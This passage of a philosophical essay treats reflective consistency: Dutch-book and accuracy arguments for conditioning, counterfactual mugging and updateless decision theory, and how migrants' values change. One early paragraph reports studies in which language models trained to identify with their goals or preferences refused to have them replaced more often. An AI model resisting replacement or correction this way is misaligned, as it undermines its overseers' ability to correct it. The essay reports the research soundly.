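Later work found even fewer cycles, but also other kinds of inconsistency. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that the chance of a cycle fell below 1 per cent in the largest models tested. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a stricter test, which improved an option in steps and checked whether the model ever became less likely to choose it over a fixed alternative. GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3 per cent of cases without reasoning and 58.6 per cent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better, at 54.1 and 74.3 per cent, so a larger model did not always have more coherent preferences.

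Hao and Ho (2026) ran an experiment closer to Gandhi's choice in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They trained five models to use "I" for a particular thing, such as their goal or their preferences, without teaching them to value or protect it. Models that identified with their preferences refused to have them replaced 24 percentage points more often than before the training, and models that identified with their goal refused to have it replaced 8 points more often. The models that identified with their goal also agreed to be shut down in 95 per cent of responses if an identical system would take over, compared with 47 per cent for the untrained models. This fits the idea that an agent protects itself as a means to its goal, although the models were only answering questions about hypothetical situations.

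In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own standing instructions in 54 runs. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the rewritten instructions and remained stable, even in a run of 101 rounds. Stroganov measured what the models wrote, not how they then behaved, so a model could have kept the word "honesty" while becoming less honest.

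## When learning makes an agent depart from its own earlier plan

An agent that revises its beliefs by conditioning follows a fixed rule that is part of its decision algorithm. To be reflectively consistent, the agent must approve of this rule as well as its goals. There are good arguments that it would approve, but in one puzzle an agent that acts on what it has learned would pay to decide differently.

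### Bets against other ways of updating

The woman who was thinking of moving to a new district gives a good report a probability of 0.5. Given a good report, her probability that the district is safe is 0.8. Suppose she is cautious and plans to adopt a probability of only 0.6 if the report is good. David Lewis and Paul Teller showed that a bookmaker who knows of such a plan can win money from her whatever happens. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, gives a general formula for the bets. With these numbers, they work as follows:

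1. Before the report arrives, the bookmaker sells her a ticket for $80 that pays $100 if the district is safe. He will refund the $80 if the report is bad.
2. They also bet on the report itself. He pays her $10 if it is good, and she pays him $10 if it is bad.
3. If the report is good, he buys the ticket back for $60.

She considers each price fair when she agrees to it.

| | Good report | Bad report |
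|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket | −$80 | $0 (refunded) |
| Bet on the report | +$10 | −$10 |
| Sells the ticket back | +$60 | $0 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 |

Her certain loss equals the stake times the probability of a good report times the gap between 0.8 and the probability she plans to adopt. If she planned to adopt 0.9, the bookmaker could take the other side of each bet and win $5. If she planned to condition, the gap would be zero and he could not guarantee a win this way.

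Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that she would foresee the bets and refuse the first one. But then she would be refusing a bet she considers fair because she knows how she will update later, which suggests that she already disapproves of her plan. David Christensen objected that a person's beliefs at different times need not fit together any more than two people's beliefs do. Briggs replies that planning requires more agreement between earlier and later selves than between strangers, and that nobody should adopt a policy for revising beliefs that makes no sense from their current point of view. Christensen's objection, like Hedden's objection to dynamic consistency, is weaker against reflective consistency, because the woman compares the policies at a single time.

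### The most accurate plan

Avoiding losses to a bookmaker is an odd reason to believe something. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, instead compare updating plans by how accurate an agent can expect its beliefs to be. A common penalty for inaccuracy is the square of the difference between a probability and the truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. After a good report, the woman's expected penalty for adopting 0.8 is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Her expected penalty for adopting either 0.6 or 1 would be 0.20.

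For every possible report, the conditional probability has the lowest expected penalty. A plan's expected penalty is the average over the reports, so conditioning is also the best plan overall. Greaves and Wallace prove that it is the only best plan under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* assumes that any set of probabilities, when used to calculate expected penalties, gives itself a lower one than it gives any alternative. Plain distance from the truth doesn't meet this condition. It would give 0.8 an expected penalty of 0.32 and certainty only 0.20, so the woman would plan to exaggerate her confidence. That seems a good reason not to measure accuracy by plain distance.

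*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) describes Brown's parallel argument about acts. If an agent will use its new beliefs to choose an act, no updating rule has a higher expected utility than conditioning. Like the calculation for the district, the argument leaves out cases where the act planned for one observation affects what happens after another.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

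Someone who expects to condition on accurate evidence has reason to trust the beliefs they will end up with. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection:

P now(A | P later(A) = r) = r

Anyone who obeys it has a present probability equal to the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. The woman expects to end up at 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances, and her present probability is 0.5. The bookmaker's bets also work, with small changes, against people who violate Reflection. Briggs nevertheless discusses several cases in which they seem right to violate it:

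- A drug makes people 99 per cent sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they will take it should not start believing now that they can fly.
- A woman eating spaghetti knows that she will forget this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti 10 per cent of the time. She should not doubt what is on her plate.
- A coin toss decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. Those who go by sea have false memories of the mountains when they arrive. A traveller on the mountain path knows where she is, but on arrival she will think the two routes equally likely, even though nobody has tampered with her memory.
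- An agnostic expects to become a believer if he enrols at a university where the professors think people may choose their beliefs. His enrolment is not evidence that God exists.

Briggs concludes that people should obey Reflection only if they are certain that they will condition on true evidence. Otherwise they should correct for the distortion they expect. For example, a magician is about to say how a coin landed, and he is so persuasive that you will be certain he is right. You now think there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows and a 10 per cent chance that he is guessing. If he says heads, the probability of heads should be 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, which is 0.05 less than the certainty you will feel.

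The bets do not refute this, because they reveal what Briggs calls self-doubt rather than incoherence. Someone who plans not to condition would lose the bets against her in every possible situation. The woman with the spaghetti loses hers only because she will in fact forget, and she could win the same bets if her memory held. She can fully approve of conditioning and still expect to fail at it, so she would like to replace her memory rather than her rule for updating.

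### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a 2009 LessWrong post, describes a case in which an agent updates perfectly and still regrets how it will choose. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. If it landed tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it landed heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts you would have paid on tails.

| Policy | Tails | Heads | Expected gain |
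|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, anyone who wanted money would choose to be a person who pays. But you learn about the game only when Omega says that the coin landed tails and asks for the $100. Paying will gain you nothing, since you will never meet Omega again.

A reader of the post compared this to a neighbour who buys a $100 lottery ticket on your behalf while you are out. The ticket has an even chance of winning $10,000, but it loses, and the neighbour asks for the $100. Many people would feel they owed it. Another reader answered that you will still live next to the neighbour, so the $100 also buys goodwill.

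*Embedded Agency* describes a card game that has the same structure as the mugging but needs no superhuman predictor. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars, so she loses nothing if she shows a low card. But Bob reasons well, so if she shows every low card, he will know that a hidden card is high, and each high card will cost her $1. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents each time. To keep her high cards secret, she has to lose 25 cents on each low card, even though she could avoid that loss by showing it.

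### Choosing by the original probabilities

Under updateless decision theory, which grew out of Wei Dai's 2009 proposal, an agent facing Omega pays. It gives each policy an expected utility using the probabilities it had before it observed anything:

EU(policy) = Σ P original(world) × U(what happens in that world if the agent follows the policy)

The agent then takes the action that the best policy assigns to what it has observed. It still gives heads a weight of one half after seeing tails.

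*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that the agent has to leave its observations out of the evaluation as well as choose a policy instead of an act. If it first conditioned on tails, the policy of paying would have an expected value of −$100. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that an agent that chooses a policy without conditioning on its observations does at least as well as one that conditions, because it can always choose the policy of acting as though it had conditioned. In the case of the district, the two agents would act alike.

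An updateless agent can be certain that the coin landed tails, and Greaves and Wallace's argument gives it no reason to believe otherwise. But it doesn't use that certainty when it compares policies. So the mugging is an objection to choosing acts by updated beliefs, not to updating the beliefs.

### One unchanging rule that the agent would pay to replace

An agent that conditions on what it learns and then maximises expected utility runs the same program throughout, and its goal is money both before and after the toss. If it hears about the game before Omega makes its prediction, it would pay up to $4,950 to become an agent that pays on tails. Once it has seen tails, it would pay up to $100 to be released from that commitment.

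So this agent, like the woman who planned to wait for £100 and then took £50, has a fixed algorithm but is not reflectively consistent. One could blame her change of mind on an unusual formula for impatience, but the agent facing Omega does not discount the future at all and has made no mistake about the coin. Its plan also covered what to do on tails, so it cannot claim to have learned something the plan did not allow for.

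Economists usually expect updating to prevent such reversals. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, notes that dynamic consistency is compatible with expected utility and with consequentialism, which in this field means roughly that only what can still happen should affect a choice. Dynamic consistency and consequentialism conflict for people who dislike unknown odds. In the mugging they conflict even when everyone knows the odds, because Omega makes the payment on heads depend on the choice on tails.

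### Whether better information should decide

People normally assume that someone who knows more can choose better. In *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, Schwarz defends a principle of this kind, General Preference Reflection. Under this principle, if you prefer A to B given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer A without knowing the answer. In Newcomb's problem, a friend who could see into the closed box would advise you to take both boxes whatever she saw, so Schwarz thinks you should take both. Someone who violates the principle may choose A and then, on hearing the answer, pay a fee to switch to B.

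Arif Ahmed offers a counterexample to the principle. A soldier can spend his money on armour or on drink before a battle, and should obviously buy the armour. Suppose a time traveller will first tell him whether he survives. Armour seems a waste if he will die and unnecessary if he will live, so it seems he would prefer the drink whatever he heard. Schwarz replies that a soldier who hears he will die, and goes without armour, should expect to die from a blow that armour would have stopped. He can't be content with that choice, so it is not true that he would prefer the drink whatever he heard. Schwarz believes causal decision theory satisfies the principle, but he had no proof.

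The mugging is different because the better option depends on the coin. Refusing is better by $100 given tails, but being someone who would have paid is better by $10,000 given heads. General Preference Reflection therefore does not apply, so an agent can obey it at every moment and still abandon its plan. The agent does break another principle Schwarz discusses, that if it is rational to choose a plan, it is rational to carry out each step. He found that an attractive form of causal decision theory also breaks this principle in a variant of Newcomb's problem. The question in the mugging is whether an agent that has learned only true things should sometimes defer to the plan it made when it knew less.

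### A bargain in a world that is not actual

DiGiovanni thinks the agent should not pay. Paying is the best policy only under probabilities that the agent no longer has, so he thinks appealing to them begs the question. He accepts that it could be reasonable for an agent to convince itself beforehand that it should be updateless. But he worries that people will mistake intentions for commitments. Someone who intended to pay but could still have refused may give up money without ever having had the benefit of being predictable.

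According to Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, decision theorists commonly hold that it is sometimes better to be irrational. For example, a man would be safe from blackmail if nobody could rely on him to pay hush money, even to protect himself. On this view, an agent disposed to pay Omega would be lucky, but paying would still be irrational.

Supporters of updatelessness can answer that the standard theory also favors one standpoint. Greene (2013) observes in *Rationality and Success* that the theory requires agents to evaluate their options from their standpoint at the time of decision. In *Coherent Care*, Abram Demski argues that we should judge a way of deciding by its average results over the whole problem, including the cases where the coin lands heads. He regards an agent as a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and thinks good advice would not make those decisions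 work against one another.

A symmetrical version of the game strengthens this answer. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $9,900. One that always refuses, because paying now can't affect the prediction, gets nothing. The gain is in the actual world, so the refuser can't object that paying is a sacrifice for an imaginary one, as it still can in Nesov's version.

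If Omega makes its predictions by simulating people in detail, even an agent that conditions on what it has learned might pay. When Omega asks for the money, the agent can't tell whether it is the real person or the simulation. If it thinks the two are equally likely, and would want the real person to have the money even if it were the simulation, paying is again worth an expected $4,950. This argument doesn't apply if Omega predicts in another way, such as from records of how people have behaved.

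The disagreement may partly be about what the agent wants. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai writes that indexical values, which concern what happens to oneself, are not reflectively consistent. A selfish person cares about both of the people they might become before the toss, but only about the one they are afterwards. Updateless decision theory avoids this change by giving the agent a utility function over whole worlds, which leaves out indexical values. Humans seem to have such values, so a person who refuses to pay might be acting on a preference that has changed since they made the plan, rather than using a bad decision rule.

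### Which earlier standpoint

An agent that defers to its earlier self also has to decide how far back to go. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the one-half probability of heads comes from. Paying is the better policy as long as heads has a probability above 1 in 101. Someone who would have agreed to pay before examining the coin might refuse after examining it and becoming almost sure that it would land tails.

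Which earlier standpoint an agent defers to can matter even if everyone agrees about the coin. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. Suppose you open a box that contains No-mega with probability 0.4 and Omega with probability 0.6. Before you open it, a policy of paying Omega is worth 0.6 × $4,950 = $2,970, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.4 × $10,000 = $4,000. If Omega then comes out and the coin lands tails, an agent that follows the policy it would have chosen before opening the box will refuse, while one that follows the policy it would have chosen between the opening and the toss will pay.

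Cole Wyeth, in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, found that supporters of the theory disagreed on how far back to go. Some would go back to before the agent existed, when it knew nothing about the universe. Wyeth objects that this would amplify any errors in the agent's starting probabilities. If the agent also kept its original beliefs about mathematics, it might follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about a calculation. *Embedded Agency* adds that the theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, which no agent smaller than its world can do.

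Wyeth suggests that an agent could instead use everything it knows now to choose its commitments. Such an agent would do well with any predictor it had expected to meet. But it would refuse to pay Omega in Nesov's story, where it hears of the game only after the coin toss. Wyeth thinks it is reasonable to ask no more of an agent than that. Demski accepts that the need for a prior is a real drawback of the theory. He says one possible solution is to include a prior in the agent's state of mind alongside its current probabilities, which might let the agent revise the prior when it thinks of new possibilities. Wei Dai himself is no longer sure that the theory is on the right track.

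An agent may be able to keep its first assumptions most of the time and still drop them when they fail. Weinstein (2012) studies a decision-maker who almost always follows Bayes' rule but occasionally abandons a model of the world that has failed a test. Each such change breaks the original plan and gives a bookmaker a chance to profit at the agent's expense. Weinstein proves that if the changes are rare, the bookmaker can guarantee itself only small winnings.

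## What reflective consistency requires of someone entering a new environment

A reader in a 2009 LessWrong thread described a timid visitor who is content with the teacup ride until they try the roller coaster. The reader suspected that a theory of fixed preferences might apply only to ideal agents. Others in the thread offered different explanations.

One commenter treated the ride as new information. The visitor expects to hate the roller coaster, someone makes them ride it, and they find out they were wrong. The commenter thought this kind of preference change was compatible with the theory, provided the visitor had not known about it in advance.

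Another commenter said there are three possible outcomes, not two, because a ride may or may not teach the visitor to enjoy roller coasters. The visitor might rank a ride that teaches them this first, the teacups second, and a ride that only frightens them last. Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 4 and −5. The roller coaster is then the better choice if the chance of learning to enjoy it is above 60 per cent. The visitor's ranking is the same before and after the ride, and they gain the ability to enjoy something they already wanted to enjoy.

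Psy-Kosh suggested that the visitor might really want to ride but lack the willpower. He also suggested that riding might be like taking an addictive drug. People may like the drug once they have taken it, but that gives them no reason to start. If the visitor sees a love of roller coasters this way, riding would change their preference, and their current preference would count against riding.

### Sorting an expected change

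All these explanations fit a visitor who queues for the teacups in the morning and the roller coaster in the afternoon, since choices alone often cannot separate a change of belief from a change of taste. Someone who expects to change can learn more by asking three questions:

1. Would the change disappear if someone corrected a belief?
2. Would the person approve of the change now, if they knew what would cause it?
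3. Would their later rule for choosing give a different verdict on the same facts and feelings?

Suppose the visitor comes to like the roller coaster because they now believe that the safety bar will hold. Only their belief has changed, and they will go back to the teacups if an engineer tells them that the bar is faulty. A real love of speed would remain after that correction, but it need not involve a new rule either. Perhaps the visitor would always have chosen a thrilling ride over a merely pleasant one, and no ride had thrilled them before. If they used to avoid thrills even when they knew they would enjoy them, and now seek them out, their rule has changed.

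No single answer is enough. The bereaved person might enjoy company again if the letter turned out to be a mistake, even though the news never gave them a reason to stop enjoying it. The smoker who wants a pill to remove the desire for cigarettes approves of a change that may overwrite part of their decision rule.

### One emigrant, several changes

Suppose a woman who sends part of her wages to her parents every month is about to move abroad. She might change in any of these ways:

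| Change after the move | Would correcting a belief undo it? | Would she approve now? | Different verdict on the same facts and feelings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stops sending money because she thinks her parents now have a pension | Yes | Yes | No |
| She comes to love sour soups | No | Yes | No |
| She becomes readier to defend strangers against bullies | No | Yes | Yes |
| She comes to think that grown children owe their parents nothing | No | No | Yes |

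Bricker explains in *Prudence* (1980) why the soup creates no conflict between the emigrant's earlier and later selves. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A diner who orders a huge meal may also want dessert, but only if they will still want it when it comes. If they know they will be too full, they do not now prefer to get it. The emigrant's wish to go on eating her mother's dumplings is probably conditional in this way, but she wants her parents to have enough to live on whether or not she will still care.

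A woman who wishes she were braver is not reflectively consistent about her timidity. Becoming braver would change her decision rule, but she would welcome the change, and it would make her more consistent. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, summarises Agnes Callard's account of this kind of growth, which Callard calls aspiration. People sometimes pursue something when they only partly understand what is good about it, as when someone who does not yet appreciate fine cooking sets out to learn to.

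The table leaves out one way she could lose her concern for her parents. After years apart, she might love them less. Her rule could still be to help the people she loves, and the same feelings would still lead to the same choices. But the prospect of loving her parents less would appall her now, and she has as much reason to prevent that as to prevent a change in the rule itself.

Ammann argues that a value has really changed if the person could have gone a different way. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist or to support a strong state that keeps the peace. If experience decides which, the child did not already hold the adult's view. The same test helps answer a defender of fixed preferences who says the emigrant always held her new view of family duty without knowing it. If she would adopt one view in Stockholm and the opposite view in Seoul, she probably isn't discovering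 what she thought all along, unless the two cities would teach her different facts.

People can also learn about a country for decades without adopting its values. *Integration gaps persist despite immigrants' value assimilation* (Suárez and Hannikainen, 2025) describes Nancy Holten, who moved from the Netherlands to Switzerland as a child. By 2017 she had lived there for thirty years, become fluent in Swiss German and raised two children. But she campaigned against hunting, piglet racing and cowbells, and her application for citizenship failed twice.

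### How much migrants' values change

*Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, 2014) is one of the few studies to follow migrants over time. The researchers recruited 418 Poles within three months of their arrival in Britain, surveyed them again nine and eighteen months later, and analysed the answers of the 151 who stayed in Britain and completed all three surveys. Participants rated how much they resembled descriptions of people with various values. The researchers then subtracted each participant's average rating from each of their ratings, so a score shows how highly someone rated a value compared with their other values.

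Only two of the ten values changed significantly on average. The scores below come from a shorter set of questions, whose answers the researchers could also compare with national surveys of people aged 20 to 40.

| Value | People in Poland | Migrants on arrival | Migrants after 18 months | People in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction (independent thought and action) | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
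| Power (status and dominance) | −0.67 | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.93 |

On the full questionnaire, the migrants' rating of self-direction rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation and their rating of power by about a third. Neither change is clear evidence that they adopted British values. Their rating of self-direction was closer to the British level when they arrived than 18 months later, and their rating of power moved towards both the British and Polish levels.

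The migrants' values as a whole provide better evidence. The overall difference between their values and those of people in Britain fell from 0.31 on arrival to 0.26 and then 0.16. (The paper labels these figures *d*, but they match the formula for partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation explained by the difference between the groups.) But Bardi and colleagues compared the later surveys only with Britain. People who have just emigrated may have unusual priorities for a while, so some of the change could be a return to what was normal for them.

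The same paper reports much less change in people whose lives changed less. The values most relevant to the job did not shift significantly among 39 English police recruits over nine months, nor did the most relevant values among 131 psychology students and 65 business students over two years. These people had largely chosen settings that suited them. For example, in the second week of training, the recruits already valued conformity and power more than other people their age. Bardi and colleagues suggest that values change most when nearly everything else in a person's life changes, because someone who has only changed jobs can still pursue their old values outside work.

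Values can also change without moving towards those of the new country. In *Personal Values Before and After Migration* (2011), Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo followed Ingrian Finns, whose families had lived in Russia for generations, as they moved to Finland. Security became more important to them, although Finns do not rank it especially highly. Bardi and colleagues suggest that this probably happens because migrants feel less secure. A fixed rule could produce this change, just as it can make food more valuable to an animal when it is hungry.

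Larger surveys find that immigrants come to resemble the people around them. Using answers from 261,830 people in 27 European countries, Suárez and Hannikainen found that immigrants' values were closer to those of natives the longer they had been there. But they warn that their measure cannot show which group had changed. Rudnev (2014), in *Value Adaptation Among Intra-European Migrants*, also concludes that migrants' values probably change, but the data compare different people at one time. *Acculturation Among Newly Arrived Immigrants in Sweden* avoids this problem by surveying the same 1,209 immigrants in 2021 and 2024. In its preliminary results, the immigrants' opinions on 34 issues became modestly more liberal, and tended to move further towards positions that native-born Swedes supported more strongly.

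None of these studies can show whether a change in values came from learning or overwriting. A Polish migrant may rate independence more highly because she has discovered that she can afford to live alone, and she might lower her rating again if her rent doubled. Bardi and colleagues suggest that the migrants came to value independence because they had more opportunities to be independent. Goodwin, Polek and Bardi (2012), in *Temporal Reciprocity of Values and Beliefs*, found that Polish migrants' values and beliefs influenced each other over time. Some of the value changes may therefore follow from changes in belief, but a belief can also cause a new value without being a reason for it.

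A survey could get closer to an answer by fixing the facts. Researchers could ask people, before they emigrate and again some years later, about a father who needs £100 a month and can get it only from his child abroad, who loves him and can easily afford it. If the migrants accepted these facts both times but changed their verdict, they would probably have changed more than their beliefs.

### Whether to go

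Suppose staying at home is worth 50 to the emigrant. Moving is worth 80 if she learns about the country, comes to like its food and grows in ways she would welcome. If the move overwrites her concern for her parents, it is worth only 20, because she foresees that they will go short of money and she minds that now. Like Gandhi considering the pill, she judges what her later self would do by what she cares about today. If p is the chance of overwriting:

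EU(move) = 80 × (1 − p) + 20 × p = 80 − 60p

Moving is therefore better than staying if p is below 0.5. If p is 0.6, moving is worth 44 and she should stay, unless she can reduce the risk. Suppose spending every summer with her family would cut the chance of overwriting to 0.2, but would itself take 5 off the value of moving.

| Option | Chance of overwriting | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 50 |
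| Move without a safeguard | 0.6 | 44 |
| Move and spend summers at home | 0.2 | 80 − 12 − 5 = 63 |

She should move and go home for the summers. She could give up as much as 18 for this safeguard before staying became the better choice. If she still gave up 5 for it, it would be worth having as long as it lowered the chance of overwriting to below about 0.42. Bardi and colleagues' explanation gives some reason to expect that keeping part of her old life would help, but they did not test any safeguards.

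For most migrants, 0.6 is probably too high. Tradition and conformity seem to be the values closest to the emigrant's sense of duty, and the Polish migrants' average ratings of both changed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Individuals' ratings changed more than the averages did. The correlation between people's first and last ratings of conformity was 0.59, while perfect stability would give 1. Imprecise measurement must account for some of that gap.

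The table also assumes that her values will not change if she stays at home. But Parfit's Russian nobleman could lose his ideals without emigrating, and she might drift away from her parents without leaving the country. If there were a 30 per cent chance of this, and life at home would then be worth 20, staying would be worth only 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41, slightly less than even the move without a safeguard.

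Governments sometimes reward the change itself. Suárez and Hannikainen report that a growing number of European states require immigrants to show that they have both learned the language and adapted to national values. Suppose the emigrant could get citizenship only by sincerely giving up her old view of family duty, and that citizenship was worth another 35 to her. The outcome in which she loses that view would then be worth 55 by her present standards. She would have reason to go even if she were certain to lose the view, just as the marble collector had reason to stop wanting more marbles.

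### Whose standards count

All these figures depend on the emigrant knowing roughly what her life abroad would be like. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called choices like emigrating big decisions, because they change who a person is and are hard or impossible to undo. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that people cannot fully know what a transformative experience will be like, or how it will change them, until they have had it. The philosopher Krister Bykvist lists becoming a parent, going to war and becoming a vampire among Paul's examples.

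Paul's objection is strongest when the value of an outcome depends on how it would feel. The emigrant may be unable to imagine the pleasures of a country she has never seen. But she can know that her parents would have less to eat if she stopped caring about them, without imagining what it would be like not to care. She also needs only a rough estimate of how much she would value the pleasures. If she spends summers at home, moving is better than staying as long as the good outcome is worth more than about 64. She may be confident that it is worth more than that without knowing whether it is worth 70 or 100.

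Paul also asks whether someone in her position should consult the self she is now or the self she would become. The nobleman in Derek Parfit's original story consults the self he is now. He expects to inherit a large estate and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that gives the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as no longer existing.

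Reflective consistency requires him only to care what happens to the peasants after he changes, not to believe this last part. His method could help the emigrant too. She could put savings into a trust that pays her parents and that she cannot cancel, so they would have the money even if she stopped caring about them. If the trust raised the value of the bad outcome from 20 to 45, moving would be worth 59 even if that outcome had a 0.6 chance, before subtracting the cost of the trust. An ordinary return ticket is a poorer safeguard, because she might not want to use it if she no longer cared about her parents.

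Binding a later self can harm her, though, if she has good reasons for changing her mind. Suppose her parents win a lottery and she falls ill and needs the money. A trust that nobody can cancel would keep paying her parents. She would do better to name someone who shares her present values and can release the money if the facts change, but not merely because she asks.

Bykvist looks for a different standard, because a standard set by preferences can change with the choice. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, he considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. The emigrant might instead be glad of whatever she chose. One commenter on the roller coaster was unsure whether people can know this about themselves in advance.

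Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) argues that how people would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to what they ought to do for their own good. On this view, if a woman is deciding whether to emigrate, it does not matter that she would despise the emigrant's life if she stayed at home. According to *The Desire Machine*, a paper about changes of desire, Bykvist endorses comparing how much each possible later self would want the life it leads.

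Suppose the emigrant would rate her life abroad at 90 if the move overwrote her values. If only the ratings of the selves who would live each life count, moving without a safeguard is worth 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 90 = 86, and moving with one is worth 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 90 − 5 = 77. By this count, she should refuse to go home for the summers because the visits would make her more likely to keep her current values. Bykvist could reply that his theory is about what is good for her, and that her parents' needs are a separate matter. She could agree that the move would be better for her and still decline to make it.

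In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Richard Pettigrew describes how his long decision about whether to adopt a child led him to think of a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. In his view, the present self decides for all of them. It must give some weight to later selves, because its decisions affect them, and perhaps to earlier ones, if it owes them gratitude for their sacrifices. It may give its own values somewhat more weight, and he does not think there is a single correct set of weights.

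If w is the weight of the later self's rating when the move overwrites her values, and the present self's rating gets the rest, that outcome is worth:

(1 − w) × 20 + w × 90 = 20 + 70w

Moving without a safeguard is then worth 44 + 42w. This is more than the 50 from staying once w is above one-seventh, so giving the later self even a small weight would reverse the decision to stay. But moving with the safeguard is worth 63 + 14w, so moving without it is better only if w is above 19/28, or about 0.68. With equal weights, moving scores 65 without the safeguard and 70 with it, so she should still spend her summers at home.

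Pettigrew's comparison with politics supports some concern for later selves, since most people think it wrong to ruin their own old age for a week's pleasure. It is less clear that a later self should have a say in whether to overwrite the present self's values. A government should consider the citizens its policies will affect, but it doesn't have to adopt a policy just because it would create citizens who approve of it. Similarly, the woman with overwritten values will exist only if the emigrant risks becoming her.

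The emigrant may already care whether her later self is happy. Her figure of 20 would then include that happiness, and adding the later self's rating would count it twice. Reflective consistency allows her to give her later self as much weight as she now thinks it deserves. Pettigrew makes the stronger claim that she owes her later self some weight even if she does not care about it.

### Later satisfaction as evidence

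Migrants' reports show how hard a later self's rating can be to interpret. *Study Lönnqvist et al. (2015)*, in the World Database of Happiness, gives figures for 85 Ingrian Finns who moved from Russia to Finland. Their average life satisfaction was 2.80 about a year before the move, 3.44 half a year after it and 3.54 after three years. *The mixed blessings of migration* (Lönnqvist, Leikas and colleagues, 2015) found that self-esteem fell over the same move. The original group had 225 members, so those who remained may have been the ones for whom the move went well.

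Most of the rise in the migrants' satisfaction came within half a year of arrival. Their values had probably not changed enough by then to explain it, so they may have been better off by the standards they brought with them. If so, their ratings would have been useful evidence for someone with similar values who was thinking of leaving Russia. A rise that came only after their values had changed would have been much less useful.

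*The Desire Machine* describes an extreme case in which a small brain operation makes people want everything that happens. From then on they are content and have no motive to act. If later approval were enough to justify a change of desire, everyone would have reason to have the operation. The emigrant would not need to go abroad, since she could learn to want whatever happened at home.

The same paper objects to judging every change by the desires a person has beforehand. People who lose a desire are less likely to satisfy it, so by this standard almost any loss of desire looks like a mistake, and adults should never have given up what they wanted as children. Bricker's point about conditional desires partly answers this objection. A child who wants to be an astronaut probably does not want to become one at 40 after losing all interest in space. The objection still applies to desires that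 are not conditional, such as a child's wish never to leave a friend.

A more serious problem is that a person's present values may be bad. Imagine a man who thinks his sisters should obey him and is about to move to Sweden. By his present standards, he has reason to guard against coming to see them as his equals. If he also wants to be fair, and would listen to a good argument that he has been unfair, he can approve in advance of losing the belief because of such an argument. If he doesn't want to be fair, he can refuse to change and still be consistent, though he may be wrong to refuse.

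*The Desire Machine* proposes that people benefit more from satisfying a desire if its object is worth wanting. This proposal would explain why the operation is bad for them and allow us to criticise the man. But it relies on a standard that does not depend only on what people want, so it requires more than reflective consistency does.

The emigrant can therefore change a great deal without being inconsistent. She may revise any belief on good evidence, even if she ends up living in a way she would once have found strange. She can let her taste in food or music drift, since she mostly wanted to keep enjoying herself. She can set out to become braver without knowing exactly what that will be like, as long as she approves now of the goal and of how the change will happen.

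But she should not accept a change merely because she expects to be pleased with it afterwards. Suppose that after five years she writes to an old friend that she has stopped sending money home and has never been happier. Before she left, her future happiness would not have reassured her about this change, but an explanation that her parents had been saving the money for her might have, because it appeals to something she already cared about.
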